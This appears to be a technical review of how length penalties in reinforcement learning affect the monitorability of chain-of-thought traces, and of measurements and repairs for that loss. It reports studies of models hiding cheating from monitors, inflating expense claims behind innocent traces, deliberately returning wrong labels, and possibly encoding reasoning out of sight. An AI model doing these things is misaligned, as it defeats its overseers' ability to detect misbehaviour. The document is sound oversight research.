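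*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trace can help a monitor predict the output only if it carries information about the output. That information isn't sufficient, because the monitor also has to be able to extract it. The score can also be zero when the computation is in the text. If a model always answers £4.08 to a question, exchanging its traces makes no difference, even if every trace contains the full calculation. The test therefore needs questions that the model answers in more than one way.

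Some systems move computation out of the text by design. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) built a model that can replace sentences of its reasoning with vectors, lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself without turning them into words. They tested it on finding plot holes in stories and on planning the next chapter of a book. Its reasoning was 77% to 92% shorter, and its performance came close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. A visible tag marks each switch to vectors, but an ordinary model trained with a length penalty has no such tag, so a reader can't see where a step is missing.

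### What the accuracy proof leaves out

Arora and Zanette prove that their length penalty preserves accuracy under idealised conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each question has a fixed list of possible responses, and the model can give them any probabilities that add up to 1.
2. At least one response to each question is right.
3. A wrong response earns nothing, and a right one always earns something, however long it is.
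4. Suppose the model with the highest expected reward sometimes gave a wrong response. Moving that probability to the right responses would raise its reward, so it could not have been the best model.
5. The best model is therefore always right.

The paper's printed definition of the best model leaves out the correctness term, so the shortest response would count as best even if it were wrong. The argument works once that term is restored.

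The same assumptions lead to another conclusion, which Arora and Zanette don't draw. The expected reward for a question is an average of the rewards for its responses, weighted by their probabilities:

$$E[R] = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

A model's average reward can't exceed the highest reward for any response, so the best model puts all its probability on the response with that reward. If the penalty always rises with length, this is the shortest correct response. For the packets question, it would be "£4.08" with no working. The proof guarantees perfect accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that any reasoning stays in the trace.

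In training, Arora and Zanette measure length against each group's average, whereas the proof treats the length function as fixed. This hardly changes the direction in which the penalty pushes, because the shortest correct answer in a group still gets the highest reward.

The most important assumption is that the model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could give the bare answer to a competition problem with complete certainty, even if a real network needs thousands of tokens to solve it. Real models have limits, which is why Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 10 points. Those limits also keep some reasoning in the text, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning loses reward when it stops doing so.

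### Models that need less writing

The limits are moving for reasons unrelated to length penalties. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's development choices affect no-CoT capability. They found that it improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the version that exists before reasoning training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

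$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is 1/10 for every token, the perplexity is 10, and raising the probability to 1/5 lowers the perplexity to 5.

The study's summary covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, but not length penalties, so its findings are not evidence that a penalty teaches a model to reason without writing out its steps. Pachocki and colleagues call no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning traces.

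A blog post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and capability without chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity often differ in other ways, such as size, so the correlation doesn't establish that lower perplexity is the cause. The post adds that architecture can increase the effect, as in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token and so allow a longer series of steps between tokens.

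Better silent reasoning can make an unchanged penalty remove more of the trace. With a fixed price of λ per token, writing *n* tokens of working raises the expected reward only if:

$$p_{\text{written}} - p_{\text{silent}} > \lambda n$$

The two probabilities are the model's chances of being right with and without the working. A penalty that preserved the working in one generation of models may remove it in the next. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty for 500 tokens is 0.05. If an older model is right 95% of the time with the working and 60% without it, the gain is 0.35, well above the penalty. If a newer model is right 95% of the time with the working and 93% without it, the gain is only 0.02, so training favours leaving the working out.

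A developer should not compare a new penalised model with an old unpenalised one. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that support monitoring in frontier models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening. A developer who compared models from different generations could mistake part of that trend for an effect of the penalty.

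### When the reasoning block disappears

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, trained the same two DeepSeek models as Arora and Zanette with a reward that favours short answers most strongly when they are already short. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer of length *L* earns:

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

The researchers trained only on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, then counted how many responses still contained a reasoning block. They do not state which model's responses they counted.

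| Test set | Original model | Penalised model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 of 1,319 | 26 of 1,319 |
| MATH500 | 500 of 500 | 162 of 500 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Ling and colleagues call this "Thought disappears". They conclude that the model can detect when a question is simple enough to answer without thinking. The pattern fits that explanation, but one of their examples shows that written working can remain in the answer when there is no separate reasoning block. In the example, two friends need $200 for a baseball camp and have earned $83 and $91. The original model adds the earnings in its trace and subtracts the total from $200, then repeats both steps in the answer, using 265 tokens in all. The penalised model uses 54 tokens and has no separate reasoning block, but its answer still contains "$83 + $91 = $174" and "$200 - $174 = $26".

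As in Arora and Zanette's currency example, the penalty removed one of two copies of the working, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning block would miss the copy that remains in the answer. Having the reasoning only in the answer still weakens oversight, because developers often train the wording of answers directly, which puts reasoning there under more pressure to look acceptable.

The reward would favour removing the remaining working as well. With γ = 0.5 and α = 4, the setting Ling and colleagues preferred for the 7-billion-parameter model, the 265-token response receives about 1.25 and the 54-token one about 1.54. A correct bare answer of five tokens would receive 2.79. Bare answers would therefore receive a higher average reward than 54-token responses that are always right if the bare answers were right more than about 55% of the time.

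The larger model did not go that far. At α = 8, it averaged 139 tokens on GSM8K and scored 91.9%, compared with 1,629 tokens and 92.6% for the original. An average of 139 tokens is enough to write out the working for most school problems. On MATH500, raising α from 8 to 10 cut the average from 1,362 tokens to 816, and accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.9%. If the model had learned to do the missing steps internally, accuracy should have fallen less.

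### A penalty on a larger model

Anwar and colleagues tested a length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they sampled eight responses to each science question and applied the penalty only when all eight were correct. Responses up to the median length received no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily with length, reaching 1 for the longest response. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a monitorability score.

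| | Original | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trace on GPQA science questions | 681 tokens | 315 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The lower monitorability score means that the judge found more gaps in the traces or had more trouble following them. If the answers had stayed right, the gaps would suggest that the model was doing some steps silently. But accuracy fell by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 19 on AIME, so the model had also stopped doing some steps that it needed. Scoring coverage only on questions that the model gets right both before and after training would better separate silent steps from missing ones.

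Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that affect the answer. They cut each trace off at later and later points, let the model continue several times from each point, and calculated how often it reached the trace's final answer. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence.

On GPQA-Diamond, 41.9% of the original model's traces had at least one consequential passage, compared with 37.4% after 200 steps of training, a difference small enough to be chance. The average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, but the share of passages that were consequential changed little, from 29.0% to 26.4%. The penalty seems to have removed consequential and inconsequential text in similar proportions, because removing only padding should have roughly tripled the share of consequential passages.

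More than half of the original traces had no consequential passage, so a trace that lacks one after training doesn't show that the penalty moved computation out of the text. The test can also miss useful steps, because removing a step has no effect on the answer if the model can write it again when it continues.

A rise in no-CoT accuracy after training with a length penalty, compared with an unpenalised control, would be direct evidence that computation had moved out of the text. Ling and colleagues do not report this comparison, and neither do Anwar and colleagues for their shortened model or Arora and Zanette in the paper that contains the proof. Their results allow for silent computation but do not demonstrate it.

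### Control over the trace

A trace can also become less useful because the model gets better at choosing what to write in it. OpenAI calls this ability chain-of-thought controllability, and measures it by giving the model instructions about its reasoning, such as not to use a certain word in the trace. Good control could let a model write a misleading trace, whereas high no-CoT capability may let it work without one.

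In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control was higher in larger models but fell with longer reasoning and more post-training. It judged control unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control. The two findings may come from different kinds of training, but developers can no longer assume that more training will keep control low.

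Anwar and colleagues measured control in their penalised model. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B followed 3.2% of the instructions about its trace, and after 200 steps it followed 9.1%. Some of this rise is automatic, because a shorter trace has fewer opportunities to break a rule. The researchers adjusted for length using a relationship from earlier tests of control:

$$C_{681} = C(L)\left(\frac{681}{L}\right)^{-0.368}$$

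Here *C*(*L*) is the share of instructions followed at a median length of *L* tokens, and 681 is the original model's median. At 230 tokens, the adjusted figure is 6.1%, so about half of the rise remains. The comparison has no unpenalised control, so the remaining rise may come from the penalty or from reinforcement learning in general. The comparison also measures only whether a model can shape its trace when asked, so it doesn't show whether a model does so to avoid a monitor.

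### Leftover reasoning or hidden reasoning

Contributors to an online forum have disagreed about whether a length penalty would make traces more honest or less. The discussion began with the idea of vestigial reasoning, which is text that the model doesn't use but still writes because it once accompanied high rewards.

The main example is a model that approves or rejects loans according to a secret rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance. Each reward reinforces both the decision and whatever the trace said, such as a remark about the applicant's income. The model eventually learns to apply the rule without writing it down, but it keeps making the remarks about income. When a researcher forced the trained model to answer immediately, it made mostly the same decisions.

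Supporters of a penalty think it would remove this leftover text, because useless tokens would now reduce the reward. The remaining text would then be closer to the reasoning the model actually uses. Another argument for a penalty is that a longer trace has more room for hidden messages, since a model can spread a secret over thousands of ordinary words.

Opponents of length penalties reply that a penalty rewards a model for packing more meaning into each word, which could lead to a code that people can't read. One version of this objection is that a model should be free to ramble, because training it to choose every word carefully may also teach it to choose words that avoid suspicion. Text the model no longer needs can also have some value, because it may show how the model once approached a question.

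Which side is right probably depends on the task. In the loan example, the model doesn't need a trace, so a strong penalty would probably remove it, leaving no pressure to develop a code and nothing for an overseer to read. On a problem that the model can't solve without writing, some text has to remain, and pressure towards compact or coded language is more plausible. No experiment in the forum discussion tests either prediction with a length penalty.

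One contributor described a related experiment in which a model filed expense claims. Training rewarded the model for getting more money and penalised it for writing down a plan to lie. The model learned to claim too much while writing innocent traces, and it kept doing so when the contributor deleted the trace. It could inflate the numbers without writing a plan anywhere, so it had not hidden one in the wording.

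## Choosing or repairing a penalty so that the trace stays useful

A length penalty is worth keeping if it saves clearly more tokens than the same training without one, and if overseers can still learn what they need from the shorter trace. If the trace has lost too much information, the easiest remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Anwar and colleagues restored part of the lost information with further training, but stopping the penalty earlier would have done about as well on two of their three test sets.

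### What to measure and when

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) recommends developing measures of monitorability that can guide decisions about training and release. A developer using a length penalty should set limits on the loss of monitorability before training, because a small loss is easy to excuse once the savings from shorter traces are visible. The limits below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

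| Measurement | When | Weaken the penalty if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and length, on easy and hard problems | Before training, at every checkpoint, before release | Accuracy is 3 points below its best at two checks in a row and length is still falling |
| Coverage of the trace, for each kind of task | Before training, at some checkpoints, before release | Coverage falls on questions the model still gets right |
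| Silently swayed answers in a hint test | Before training, at some checkpoints, before release | Their share of all questions rises above the control's |
| Wrong first answers that the model corrects | Before training and before release | The model corrects clearly fewer of them than the control does |
| Accuracy when the model must answer at once | Before training and before release | It rises more than the control's, on tasks that overseers monitor |
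| Bad behaviour caught by a monitor that reads the trace | Before training and before release | The monitor catches fewer cases, or no more than one that sees only the model's actions |

The control is a model trained the same way but without the penalty. Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to the trace generally did better than those with access only to actions. If a penalised model's trace doesn't give a monitor that advantage, it is no longer useful for oversight, even if it is still readable.

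Coverage is practical to measure at checkpoints because a language model can score it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* tested its language-model judge by deliberately damaging traces. Deleting the most important step lowered the coverage score but often left the legibility score intact. Developers can repeat this test on their own model's traces before trusting the judge.

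Evaluations of a penalty should report results separately for each kind of task. In a forum comment on Guan and colleagues' study, Andresen noted that monitorability declined on some tasks, which the study's average obscured. On science questions with a planted hint, for example, OpenAI's models wrote shorter traces as training went on and became harder to monitor. The models could manage these tasks with less reasoning, so a length penalty is likely to remove reasoning from the same traces first.

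If a model fails one of these tests, the developer should try the latest checkpoint that passes all of them. If that checkpoint saves too few tokens, the next step is a new run with a weaker penalty. Dropping the penalty makes sense if the control saves nearly as many tokens, or if every version that saves a useful amount fails a test that matters for the model's job.

A rough calculation can help with borderline cases. Suppose a service answers a million requests a month at 4,000 tokens each, and pays 5 cents per 1,000 tokens, or $200,000 a month. The penalised model would save 15% more than the control, or $30,000. Suppose also that 1% of requests contain something that could improperly sway the answer, and that the share of those requests where it does so without the trace mentioning it rises from 7% to 11%. Overseers would miss 400 more cases a month, so the developer would save $75 for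 each extra case missed. That might be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for bank transfers.

If a model only tutors schoolchildren in arithmetic, overseers may not need the trace at all. Accuracy and correction rates could then be enough to judge the penalty. *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports no critically bad side effects from a correct-only penalty, despite the laziness and shortcuts described earlier. This gives some support for using a moderate correct-only penalty when little is at stake.

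### Comparing the options

| Option | Tokens saved | What it preserves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder penalty or earlier checkpoint | Often most of them | More of every kind of text | Somewhat longer responses |
| Budget that the user can raise | Depends on the setting | Longer reasoning on request | Thin traces at low settings |
| Penalty on low-importance steps | Up to 62% in one study | Steps that lead to the answer | No protection for sentences that matter only to overseers |
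| Summary for users, full trace for overseers | None | The whole trace | Full cost of generating the trace, plus the summary |

**A milder penalty** should usually be tried first, and Anwar and colleagues' results show why. The original GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 881 tokens per trace on GPQA-Diamond. (The shorter lengths in the previous section come from the test of control over the trace.) The first 100 steps of training with the penalty cut 514 tokens and lowered the monitorability score by 0.18. The next 100 steps cut only 106 more tokens but lowered the score by another 0.14, nearly four times as much per token removed.

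Of the 19 points lost on AIME, 17 were lost in the first 100 steps, so even 100 steps were too many for hard mathematics. A developer who had tested accuracy during training would have stopped sooner. With GRPO, using an earlier checkpoint is also a more reliable way to get a milder effect than reducing the coefficient, because the coefficient can cancel out.

**A budget that the user can raise.** A developer can train effort settings with the budget rewards covered earlier. The model can still reason at length, and only users who need that pay for it. But the paying customer usually chooses the setting, not the overseer, and a customer who wants a cheap answer will pick low effort even if the model is about to delete files. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum effort for risky tasks.

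Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, but length doesn't guarantee openness. In an earlier coding experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the models with the longest responses were the ones that had learned to hide their cheating from a monitor.

Several methods penalise low-importance steps, including SWAP, from Li and colleagues. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, by Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), measures a step's importance by intervening on the model's parameters. It argues that common signals, such as how much attention a step receives, reflect the model's behaviour at that step rather than the step's contribution to the answer. Its method cut average length by up to 62%. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) maps which steps support later ones, then passes credit backwards from the final answer.

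Both methods judge a step's importance by its contribution to the answer. This should protect accuracy better than a uniform per-token penalty, but like SWAP, they give little protection to sentences that matter only to an overseer. A developer who chooses a step penalty therefore still needs to run the hint test.

If users find long traces tiresome, a separate summary solves the problem without a length penalty. OpenAI argues that ordinary training favours whatever thinking helps the model reach a good answer, and a summary written afterwards doesn't change that incentive. However, it saves no computation, and outside researchers may see only the summary. The summary is sometimes enough for them. Anwar and colleagues describe a test in which summarised reasoning showed Claude Mythos Preview identifying the correct label and then deliberately returning the wrong one. But researchers can't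 tell from a summary alone what it left out.

### Rewarding a trace for being informative

The repair that Anwar and colleagues propose rewards traces with high mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. For a prompt *x*, it is:

$$I(O;Z \mid X = x) = \sum_{z,\,o} p(z, o \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid z, x)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

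Here *Z* is the trace and *O* is the output. The fraction compares the probability of an output given a particular trace with its probability when the trace is unknown.

Suppose a customer-service model gets the same refund request many times. It grants half of them and refuses the other half, so someone who has seen only the request can do no better than toss a coin. How much the trace helps depends on how closely it goes with the answer:

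| Traces | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| The same mix of traces comes before both answers | 0 bits |
| The trace argues for the answer that follows 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| The trace always argues for the answer that follows | 1 bit |
| The trace always argues for the opposite answer | 1 bit |

The last row scores 1 bit because a reader who knew about the reversal could predict every answer. Mutual information measures how well the trace predicts the output, so a trace can score high even when its ordinary meaning is false. If the model granted every request in the same words, the score would be zero whatever the trace contained, because there would be no uncertainty about the output to reduce.

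The training works as follows:

1. The model writes several traces and outputs for one prompt.
2. A program gives each trace the score from the trace-exchange test in the previous section. The score is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace in the group.
3. The program caps the scores at the group's 75th percentile. A trace that is already informative gains nothing from becoming more so, which directs the training at the least informative ones.
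4. The reward changes only how the model writes its traces. A separate penalty applies to the output, and discourages the model from changing what it tends to write after any given trace.

The penalty in step 4 discourages the model from inventing a private code. If a trace with arguments for a refund used to lead to a refund, the model loses reward when the same trace leads to a refusal. A budget, ε, sets how much change the training allows.

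### How much of the trace came back

Anwar and colleagues applied the repair to the GPT-OSS-120B models whose reasoning they had shortened with the length penalty described in the previous section. They used the same monitorability score, the geometric mean of the judge's two ratings.

After 200 steps with the penalty, the average score had fallen on other test sets as well as GPQA-Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. When the researchers took only the lowest-scoring of four traces for each GPQA-Diamond question, the score fell from 3.64 to 3.14.

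With ε = 1, the repair restored 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. The median trace grew from 261 tokens to 384, still less than half its original length. The repair training used only science questions, and it restored less of the lost monitorability on MMLU-Pro (42%) and AIME (24%).

A developer could also have stopped the penalty at step 100 and skipped the repair. The published scores allow a direct comparison, with each percentage measured against the 200-step model:

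| Test set | Stop at step 100: savings kept | Stop at step 100: monitorability regained | Repair after step 200: savings kept | Repair after step 200: monitorability regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 83% | 44% | 80% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85% | 44% | 82% | 42% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 76% | 44% | 73% | 24% |

Stopping early did better than the repair on AIME, about as well on MMLU-Pro, and worse on GPQA-Diamond. The repair's clearest advantage was on the worst GPQA-Diamond traces, where it regained 61% of the loss and stopping early regained 39%, which fits the repair's focus on the least informative traces. On the evidence so far, the repair is most useful when a developer has only the heavily penalised model, or cares most about the worst traces on tasks like those used for the repair.

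The repair also restored some accuracy, although it never rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still below the original model's 77.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of passages that changed the probability of the trace's answer rose from 26.4% to 30.7%, which could be due to chance. If the increase is real, the repair added some reasoning that affected the answer, not just more explanation.

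A repair can recover more if it starts from a less damaged model. From the 100-step checkpoint, the same training restored 75% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and raised AIME accuracy from 60.8% to 71.7%, but it kept only 38% of the reduction in length.

### What the trace has to be informative about

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar and colleagues had already proved that mutual information between trace and output is necessary for monitorability but not sufficient. Let *Y* be the property of the output that an overseer wants to predict, such as whether it breaks a rule. The information then splits into two parts:

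$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I_{\text{property}} + I_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part is what the trace reveals about *Y*, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is zero, the trace can't help predict any property of the output. But the total can be large even when the trace reveals nothing about *Y*.

Suppose the customer-service model also chooses whether to reply by email or by letter, and all four combinations of refund decision and reply method are equally likely. If its traces always reveal the method but nothing about the decision, they carry 1 bit of information about the output but don't help an overseer predict refunds.

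The first part also limits how much a monitor can gain by reading the trace as well as the prompt. If δ is the gain in accuracy for an ideal monitor, then:

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I_{\text{property}}}$$

Information here is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If a trace carries 0.02 nats about whether an action is harmful, reading it can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it misreads the trace.

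The repair therefore raises a total that may not include what an overseer needs. Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor can't do worse on any property if training only adds to the trace. But they warn that real training can delete useful text while adding other text, and that the estimated score can rise without a gain in information.

The repair has another gap in the hint test, where the overseer wants to know why the model chose its answer. A trace that ends "so the answer is A" predicts the output as well as one that ends "the professor says A, so the answer is A". The repair therefore doesn't favor the second trace, and a rise in mutual information isn't evidence that the model has become more open about hints. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not cover monitoring of the reasoning process itself.

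### Is the repair another form of pressure on the trace?

Many safety researchers oppose any reward on the trace. The blogger Zvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method they use to inspect how the model reached that output. A model rewarded for passing inspection may learn to pass while still misbehaving, and the developer then loses the means of detecting the misbehavior.

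Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. The model never learns which sentences a monitor flags, so training gives it no particular monitor to evade. *Learning to Be Monitored*, a rival method from 2026, is more open to the objection because its rewards come partly from a fixed monitor. Its final tests use three different monitors, which would help reveal traces that satisfy only the one used in training.

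One experiment supports the reply. Anwar and colleagues applied their repair to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. Cheating fell from 86% of responses to 27%. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%, though it still missed most of the cheating that remained. The repair didn't use the monitor, so the model hadn't simply learned to satisfy it.

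The reply addresses the objection that the method trains against a monitor, but not the broader objection that it trains on the trace. The reward acts directly on the words of the trace, and the model's own probabilities determine whether those words count as informative. A code that the model can use but people can't read could therefore score well. Anwar and colleagues say in the earlier paper that their reward discourages leaving reasoning out but not encoding it privately. The penalty on changed outputs, which they added later, discourages a new code but doesn't rule it out. Scoring the trace with a different model's probabilities would help, but would bring an outside reader back into the reward.

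A model that knows how its reasoning is rewarded might also write its trace to raise that reward. In the earlier paper, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of traces containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. Copying barely raised the estimated mutual information, and openly stated attempts to exploit the reward stayed at about 1%. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward, but the copying shows that knowing about it can change what a model writes in its trace.

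Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't guarantee safety either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs can start writing safe-looking traces too. Safe-looking traces can also make safe outputs more likely, so training reinforces those traces. A developer who needs this repair has already put pressure on the trace by rewarding brevity, and can either remove that pressure or add a second one to offset it. Removing it is simpler, and the step-100 results suggest that it often works as well.

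A developer who uses the repair should keep the score it trains on out of the final evaluation, because training has already raised that score. The hint test, the monitor tests and the test of control over the trace are more independent. On the test of control, the penalised model's length-adjusted score was 6.1% before the repair, 6.0% after repair with the smaller budget for change, and 7.0% with the larger one. The repaired model's traces were more informative, but it could still shape them about twice as well as the original model could.
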